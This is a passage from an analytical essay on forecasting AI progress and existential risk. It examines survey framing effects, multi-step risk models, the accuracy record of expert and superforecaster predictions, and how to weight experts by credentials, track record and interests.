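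| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with reference events | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The researchers changed the number format and added the reference events at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One thought the format alone would have a large effect, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. To that reader, 0.1% feels like a low estimate and "one in a thousand" like a high one. Another suspected the reference events were responsible, and proposed testing this by giving some people percentages with very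 rare examples and others odds with common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

Independent evidence also indicates that format matters, though none of it shows an effect this large. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than the same proportion with a larger first number, such as "5 in 100". If "1 in 20" sounds more alarming than "5%", people who want to convey mild concern will choose a smaller probability when they answer in odds. But this research is about how people react to numbers they read, and they may respond differently to format when they produce numbers themselves.

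The Institute's follow-up gives more reason to suspect the examples. When the Institute removed the lowest reference probabilities, it found that several respondents chose the lowest number on whatever list they saw. They may have been badly calibrated or only have meant that the risk is very low. Either way, "1 in 30 million" is not a considered estimate that should replace 2%, though the original 2% is no more trustworthy. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

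Yarrow cites the experiment in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* as proof that wording can bias a survey enormously. The LEAP report author who replied agreed that framing matters, but thought this was a particular problem with measuring low probabilities. That seems right, because rewording a question about three scenarios for 2030 can't shift anyone's answer by a factor of 750,000. Forecasts of extinction are much more vulnerable to framing.

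It isn't known how much the response format affects the experts' forecasts. An Institute employee, speaking personally, thought it had affected XPT's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds would have lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, XPT's final medians for AI would have been about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the gap between the groups would have almost disappeared. When Karger described the format experiment in 2024, the Institute had not yet tried it on either group.

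### Learning to forecast rare events

Researchers can study low-probability forecasts by asking about risks with known rates. Karger demonstrated this on Rodriguez, his interviewer, by asking for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure he gave of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison with lightning raised her estimate and made it more accurate. Karger acknowledged that a single example doesn't show that this usually happens.

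Karger also described a larger experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking for low and middling probabilities. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways were producing more accurate answers than others, but he didn't know whether the result would last. Even a firm result would not directly show which ways work for extinction, because there are no records to check those forecasts against, as there are for lightning. Karger suggests working gradually from lightning towards extinction with questions in between, such as how likely lightning will be to kill someone fifty years from now.

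Ordinary forecasting questions can't show whose very small probabilities are more accurate, because it would take too many of them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. That outcome had a 37% chance according to the first forecaster and 90% according to the second, so it is only about 2.5 times as likely if the second is right. It takes about 300 events, with none occurring, before the 1% forecasts look implausible at the usual 5% level, and about 3 million before one-in-a-million forecasts do. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the superforecasting programme needed questions that resolve quickly and was never meant to assess extreme risks. A superforecaster's record is therefore weak evidence that their 0.01% is better than someone else's 1%.

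Until better evidence exists, a survey can at least help respondents notice what their answers mean. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a number in more than one format and avoiding "1 in X" figures with different denominators. A surveyor could apply this to questions as well. When a respondent types 2%, the survey could show that this means 20,000 in a million, next to the rates per million of a few common and rare events. Giving half of the panel different events would show how much the examples influence the answers.

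### Risks built from several steps

Some analysts avoid asking for one small probability and break the catastrophe into steps. People may find it easier to judge several moderate probabilities than one tiny one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* of existential hazards covers related techniques, including simplified "toy" models and fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A four-step model of AI catastrophe might ask whether anyone will build sufficiently powerful AI, whether its goals will conflict with people's, whether it will gain power over them, and whether that will lead to extinction. The risk is then

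P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who judges the chance of AI gaining power without assuming that it has conflicting goals will usually get too low a result. Dividing the story into more steps can also lower the result. Four steps at 90% each yield 66%, but ten yield 35%, so a respondent who uses 90% to mean "very likely" will appear less worried if the analyst uses more steps. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, and the analyst has to add the others.

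Combining several people's answers raises another problem. Suppose a worried expert gives each of the four steps 80% and a sceptic gives each 20%. Multiplying each person's answers gives final risks of 41% and 0.16%. The analyst can pool these final risks, or pool the two answers at each step and multiply the results. A third method combines every answer at one step with every answer at the others, as if a person's answers at different steps were unrelated. This creates 16 imaginary experts, most of whom are worried about some steps and sceptical about others.

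| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's answers, then pool | 20.6% | 3.2% |
| Pool each step, then multiply | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Mix answers from different people, then pool | 6.25% | 2.7% |

Pooling the steps first lowers the arithmetic mean by more than two-thirds, because the same person gave all the high answers and pooling each step separately loses that information. If people who rate one step as likely tend to rate another as unlikely, pooling first makes the result too high, as it did for AGI and catastrophe in the earlier three-expert example. For two steps, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance between the answers, and further steps add further terms.

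The treatment of extreme probabilities was the main point in dispute over an essay that set out to "dissolve" AI risk with a multi-step model. The essay combined people's answers to the separate steps and summarised the result with the geometric mean of odds. Some readers objected to that average because it is sensitive to zeros. Another reader defended it, pointing out that in a panel of ten, one alarmed person can keep the arithmetic mean at or above a tenth of their own estimate, however low the other estimates are. This reader suggested capping extreme answers, but thought the essay's real fault was treating the answers at different steps as independent. In this reader's view, it should have calculated each person's total risk first and then taken the geometric mean of odds.

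The critic was right about the order, but how much it matters depends on which average is used. In the table, mixing people's answers changes the arithmetic mean from 20.6% to 6.25%, but it changes the geometric mean of odds only from 3.2% to 2.7%. When the final risks are small, odds are almost the same as probabilities, and the geometric mean of a set of products is the same however the answers are paired. The independence assumption therefore has little effect on the geometric mean of odds when the risks are small. It changes the arithmetic mean and the apparent disagreement much more, because it replaces two people who hold opposite views with many who hold moderate ones.

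People's answers are probably correlated. In XPT, those who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons, even though these risks are less closely related than the steps of a single argument. But the correlation needn't extend to every step. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried participants gave almost the same probability that powerful AI will exist by 2100.

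In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute correctly calculated the share of total global catastrophe risk that each respondent attributed to AI before taking the median. Among experts, the median share was 67% assuming rapid AI progress and about 30% assuming slow progress.

### Who is more worried depends on the harm

In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. This result also complicates the common view that superforecasters worry less about AI than experts do. The table compares this question with two XPT questions about catastrophes from any cause.

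| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 (XPT) | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| At least 10% of people die within a short period, by 2100 (XPT) | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 (LEAP) | 70% | 62% | 0.9 |

The ratio falls as the harm becomes less severe, and for the mildest event the order reverses. But the XPT groups were 5 percentage points apart on extinction and 11 on the loss of a tenth of humanity, so whether they disagreed more about the worse outcome depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The same people answered both XPT questions in the same year, so severity is a plausible reason for the change between them. The LEAP question went to another panel four years later and covered only AI, so severity may not fully explain the reversal.

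The public's position relative to the other groups also changes between the two questions. Its original estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI was between the XPT groups' estimates, but its 35% estimate for the smaller harm was far below those of both LEAP groups.

Superforecasters may find the smaller event easy to accept because it needs nothing unprecedented. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and $100 billion of damage would be enough even if nobody died. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was only 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress. In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether any disaster would reach that scale, and some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules first. A survey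 has to ask about both lesser harms and extinction to show how much the two groups agree about lesser harms and that they dispute whether those harms could grow into something far worse.

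## Whether expert forecasts about AI have come true

Since the 1950s, people have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, and surveys have included nearer milestones since 2016, so there is already a record of forecasts to compare with what happened.

### Predictions from before 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two other researchers had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if they gave probabilities. If they dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

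Armstrong and Sotala then compared how far away the predictions put AI. Of 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. They also tested the popular idea that experts expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

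The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. The comparison had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

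Armstrong then divided the predictions by the predictor's occupation:

| Predictors | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers have predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers, although the numbers are small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the data that has 65 predictions, without duplicates and survey results. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

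The strongest finding that still holds after the correction is that the predictions disagree. Gaps of fifty years between them were common, so most of them must be far from the true date, whatever it turns out to be.

The 15 failed predictions show that some people expected human-level AI too early, but not that the typical predictor did. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due had necessarily failed, and a prediction of 2060 could not be among them. Later predictions look as far ahead as the failed ones did, but this is weak evidence that they are wrong too, because a forecast of "twenty years" that was wrong in 1960 may turn out to be right when made in 2010.

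There is some evidence that the earliest predictors were unusually optimistic. All six predictions made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts also found that people who make public statements tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. AI experts may therefore have a reputation for always promising AI in twenty years largely because of who chooses to speak in public.

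### Milestones from the 2016 survey

Surveys with exact milestones allow a better test. In the 2016 ESPAI, researchers estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what had happened by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey.

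Outsiders can't observe what a laboratory could do if it tried, so Levermore asked whether anyone had publicly done the task. This rule is stricter than the survey's, because it counts a feasible task as not met if nobody attempted it. To allow for the extra year in the definition, he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. The table gives ten of the tasks, with the conditions for success that Grace and colleagues list.

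| Task | What counts as success | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | Yes |
| Simple facts | Answer any easily googled factual question better than an expert with internet access | 3, 5, 10 | Yes |
| Python code | Write concise, efficient, readable code for simple algorithms, given a specification and examples | 3, 10, 20 | Yes |
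| Transcription | Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 5, 10, 20 | Yes |
| School essay | Write a history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2, 7, 15 | No |
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best human players | 2, 4, 6 | No |
| StarCraft 2 | Beat the best players at least half the time, given only video of the screen | 2, 5, 10 | No |
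| Laundry | Fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | No |
| Pop song | Produce a complete recording good enough for the US Top 40 | 5, 10, 20 | No |
| Putnam contest | Match the best human entrants in this university mathematics competition | 15, 35, 55 | No |

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. The researchers' answers implied about 9, so they were very close on the overall pace. Levermore also found that the forecasts would have scored worse if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long or two-thirds as long.

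The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore gives their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and calls this fairly good, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But 31% of the tasks were met, and giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. This comparison is harsh because it requires knowing the overall rate in advance, but it shows that the differences between the forecasts for each task added little. They did add something, since randomly shuffling the 32 forecasts among the tasks would worsen the score to about 0.27 on average.

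Most of the penalty comes from six tasks that AI had done although Levermore's method gave them only a 10% chance. Five of the six involve language or code, such as transcription, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. The method contributes to the penalty by rounding down, so a task with a 10% chance by year five and a 50% chance by year ten counts as 10% in between. But drawing a straight line between the stated points leaves the score at about 0.22. The errors in the other direction were mostly in games and robotics. Researchers had given AI at least an even chance of doing the StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry tasks, but it had done none of them.

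With so few tasks, a single verdict can noticeably change the score. The researchers' score moved from 0.19 to 0.21 when Levermore changed his mind about two tasks. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, readers disputed a third verdict, that AI had not met the essay task. One cited a philosophy professor who had called an essay the best in the class before learning that the student had used ChatGPT. Levermore replied that the student might not have left the whole essay to ChatGPT. A history teacher then graded an essay written entirely by ChatGPT, on whaling and the industrial revolution, and gave it 5 out of 9. If the essay task counted as met, the researchers' score would worsen to about 0.24.

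By August 2026, ten years after the survey, the median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed, so scoring the forecasts again would be far more informative. The forecast for the Putnam contest already looks much too late. Its 50% date was 2051, yet AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. An Olympiad result doesn't meet the survey's criterion for the Putnam task, but the two contests require many of the same skills.

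ESPAI's dates for HLMI and FAOL can't be scored yet. It is possible, though, to see how much researchers have revised them:

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Large revisions toward earlier dates suggest that the previous forecasts were too late, at least if the newer ones are better informed, although well-calibrated forecasters also change their minds. The forecasts weren't consistently too late, however. For 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, respondents to the later surveys gave later dates.

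### The resolved XPT questions

The XPT's forecasts from 2022 make it possible to compare experts with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

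Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between the middle of the group and the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule, so extending the trend from past data could have done about as well as the panel.

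The forecasts had errors in opposite directions, which the overall result does not reveal. The probabilities both groups gave to the actual outcomes show that they underestimated AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
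|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result in the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Forecasters had made the same kind of error in an earlier test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

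XPT's participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Their advantage on AI might come from better knowledge or from a tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field. Two fields aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

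### How strongly the AI results favour the experts

The ratios in the last column measure how much each outcome should increase a reader's trust in the experts' forecasts relative to the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

On this calculation, the experts gave the four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI would now be more than 98% confident in the experts.

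Multiplying is correct only if learning one result would not have changed a forecaster's probabilities for the others. That is hard to believe, because all four outcomes depended on general advances in language models. A forecaster who learned that a model had done unexpectedly well on MATH would surely have raised the chance of Olympiad gold. In the extreme case, the forecaster thinks that either AI progress will be fast and all four outcomes will happen, or it will be slow and none will. The reader should then count the four results as a single surprise. The ratio is between 2.2 and 3.7, and a reader who began with equal trust ends up 68% to 79% confident in the experts.

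The results aren't completely dependent either, because both groups gave the Olympiad a much lower probability than QuALITY and so must have thought that a gold medal required something more. If the three benchmarks count as one result, with a typical ratio of 2.6, and the Olympiad counts as a second, the combined ratio is about 10. This probably still overstates the evidence, because MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematical reasoning.

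Reading the results as one shared surprise is more defensible. They favour the experts by perhaps four to one, which is some evidence, but a few later questions could easily reverse it. It also applies only to the forecasts these groups made in 2022. The superforecasters on LEAP's panel now expect AGI slightly earlier than its experts do.

### Newer forecasts from LEAP

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts after these surprises, but the median expert still underestimated progress on a difficult coding benchmark. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, years earlier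 than the median expert had forecast. The Institute says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

The error is less certain than those percentages suggest, because the set contained only 15 problems. According to a reader's comment under the post, GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A score of five is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 15% to 58%. Some superforecasters also foresaw faster progress than the median forecast, with a quarter expecting at least 60% by 2030.

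Another LEAP question was about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

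The public's forecast was therefore already too low, and the other two were no more than half an hour above the horizon already achieved, with more than seven months left. Even if the horizon took a year to double, it would pass 3.4 hours in about seven weeks and approach 5 hours by the end of December. The question concerns the longest horizon achieved by the end of 2026, so it can't be fully scored before then, but the experts' median is much more likely to be too low than too high.

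LEAP's panelists have also raised their expectations. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they compared AI in 2040 with past technologies on a scale up to 10. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The larger change among superforecasters makes sense if recent progress surprised them more. However, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, so most people largely kept their long-run view.

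### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

At least one recent forecast has predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures forecasters published in April 2025, describes how AI companies might automate their own research within a few years. When the forecasters compared it with events in mid-2026, they estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75% of the speed, an event that the scenario places twelve months after its start would happen after sixteen months.

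The authors thought that the early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, had held up well. The mid-2026 section had done worse. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured it poorly. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began, which accounts for part of the apparent delay.

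The 70% to 90% figure calls for some caution because the forecasters chose the measures and graded themselves. Their mid-2026 grading also left out older predictions, such as those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, and a prediction about Chinese computing budgets for which they had too little data. The scenario is still more useful than most public forecasts because it was specific enough for readers to dispute the grades.

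The group's model had a median date of December 2028 for an AI that outperforms human programmers, but one of the authors, Eli Lifland, also made a separate adjustment, to 2030, to allow for possible mistakes in the model. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. That is a reason to treat a model's output as one piece of evidence rather than as the forecast itself.

Surveyed forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's scores on tests of language, mathematics and code. Forecasts have more often been too early or too high when the outcome depended on robots, industrial plants, governments or the public. Researchers in 2016 expected laundry-folding robots too soon, XPT's participants expected too much carbon capture, and *AI 2027* predicted too much public attention. This pattern is rough, since it rests on few cases and different forecasters. But it suggests that an analyst shouldn't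 move every AI date earlier just because experts underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark.

### From benchmarks to transformative AI

Experts usually do well under the conditions that benchmarks provide. Armstrong and Sotala's review of research on expertise lists repeated tasks, objective measures and quick feedback among the features of problems that experts judge accurately. Forecasters of test scores see new results every few months and can correct their mistakes, as the machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's test apparently did. Transformative AI would happen only once, and someone who forecasts it for 2050 cannot correct mistakes this way.

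The two kinds of forecast may also depend on different causes. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", or steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind is easier to predict because past effort is some guide to future effort. Rising benchmark scores are good evidence about AI's future if present methods are enough to produce transformative AI, but weaker evidence if those methods lack something that no benchmark measures. Forecasters who agree about every test score can still disagree about whether present methods are enough. Transformative AI would also require businesses and governments to use AI on a huge scale, and optimists have a worse record of predicting that kind of change.

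Forecasts of catastrophe are even further removed from benchmark results, because they depend on what capable AI systems would do and how people would respond. A score on the MATH benchmark is almost no evidence about either.

The most accurate short-run forecasters in the XPT were not consistently more or less worried about the long run than the other participants. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

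This result rules out the claim that accurate forecasters in the XPT clearly sided with one camp, but it doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Accuracy on 38 questions is a rough measure of skill, and errors in the measure push the correlation towards zero. With 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.15 would miss statistical significance about half the time. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

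How a reader weights the two groups matters less than the argument about them might suggest. Averaging XPT's final medians for extinction caused by AI, 3% and 0.38%, with equal weights gives 1.7%. Applying the four-to-one result from the AI questions raises this to 2.5%, and applying the implausible 65 to 1 raises it to almost 3%. There is no good evidence for applying either ratio here, but even the larger one less than doubles the answer.

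Questions that resolve in 2030 will test the forecasts over a longer period, but some will be far more informative if the answer is yes than if it is no. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). About sixteen independent questions like this would all have to resolve no to favour the superforecasters by four to one.

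## Weighting experts by credentials, track record or test questions

Past accuracy is one reason to trust some forecasters more than others, and qualifications, motives and the quality of their arguments may be others. An analyst can use any of these to give experts unequal weights in a pooling formula, but the analyst usually knows less about AI than the experts do.

### How a novice can judge rival experts

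In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of this evidence is about the experts rather than the subject because, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains, experts have so much more training that a novice has little hope of settling the dispute directly.

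Goldman separates statements that only people in the field can check from those that anyone can check. A novice can look up a model's score on a test, for example, but can't judge a technical claim about whether training will give a more capable model goals of its own. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of expertise and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show debating skill. This sign is not much help with AI risk, because after eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration, each side could summarise the other's case well and they still disagreed.

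Agreement from other experts is good evidence only if they would have noticed a mistake. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of accepting a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Their endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. A second, equally accurate expert who judges independently multiplies the odds by four again, to sixteen times the original. But if the second expert agrees with the first 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, their agreement adds no evidence. Three such independent experts on one side therefore outweigh a hundred on the other who all follow one leader, by 64 to 4.

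Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Goldman's arithmetic holds for someone who is equally likely to follow the leader whether the leader is right or wrong, but few people follow that blindly. If a student chose one professor over another for good reasons, that choice is some evidence. AI researchers are probably somewhere between blind followers and independent judges. They check one another's work, but they also read the same papers, so counting how many hold a view overstates the evidence for it. The 241 language models that gave the same median risk as ESPAI's researchers are close to Goldman's case of blind following, because they learned from what people had already written.

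Credentials don't separate the two sides either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun has dismissed the idea. Goldman points out that a credential reflects the agreement of the people who award it. The people who gave this award were judging the winners' research, not their ability to forecast its effects on society.

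Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only specialists can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether they were right. Novices can check forecasts of AI benchmark scores in the same way within a year or two, but they can't check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time for the result to be useful. Goldman would also give some trust to people whom proven experts have trained or recommended, but this works only if those people forecast the same kind of thing as those experts.

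### Interests and inside knowledge

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests matter. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Bias might not explain the whole gap, because companies may fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

Staff at AI companies are harder to weight because they have both the best information and the strongest financial interests. They have used models that nobody outside has seen, and many own shares in their employer. Their interests don't all favour the same forecast, because a company is worth more if investors expect powerful AI soon but faces less regulation if the public thinks AI is safe. Other experts have interests too. A safety organisation may raise money more easily if people are worried, and an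 academic who has built a career on a rival method may prefer to believe that current systems will soon reach their limits. An analyst who excluded everyone with a stake would have few well-informed people left.

It is more useful to ask what each person would have said if the evidence had been different. Suppose an employee would publicly call the risk low 90% of the time if the company's private evidence were reassuring and 70% of the time if it were alarming, and would otherwise give a warning. A reassuring statement multiplies the odds that the evidence is reassuring by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A warning multiplies the odds that it is alarming by 0.3/0.1, or 3. These percentages assume that warnings go against the company's interests. If warnings also make its product look impressive, they are weaker evidence.

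Goldman is more concerned about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice can't discover them by asking another member of the field. In AI, people tend to choose work on a technology they already expect to be powerful or dangerous. This can affect the field's average forecast even if they are sincere.

### What credentials predict

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of whether credentials predict accuracy. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they were little more accurate than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. A doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made hardly any difference. Style of thinking mattered more, as people who drew on many ideas and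 were willing to revise their views did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues gave factual questions to 123 experts in scientific fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, participants rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten questions in private, saw the group's answers and, in most workshops, discussed them before answering again.

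Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94. These ratings correlated much less strongly with accuracy. The table gives the correlation between an expert's status, as rated by colleagues, and the size of their errors, so a negative number means higher-status experts were more accurate.

| Workshop | Experts | First answers | Second answers |
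|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only 20 people, even a correlation of 0.44 would barely reach significance. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted by size, is about −0.18 in both rounds. People with higher status therefore seem to have been slightly more accurate, but status explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The group's average second answer was usually at least as accurate as the first answer of its most highly regarded member.

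*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result for 76 people in a study of natural resource management. Title, employer, nationality and age made no clear difference to their performance. There was some evidence that the 54 people who had published a technical report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

Expertise does matter when the difference in knowledge is large. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which experienced teachers did significantly better than students on technical questions. In XPT, the public scored far below both experts and superforecasters. Credentials can help keep unqualified people off a panel, but they are a poor guide to how much weight each qualified member should get.

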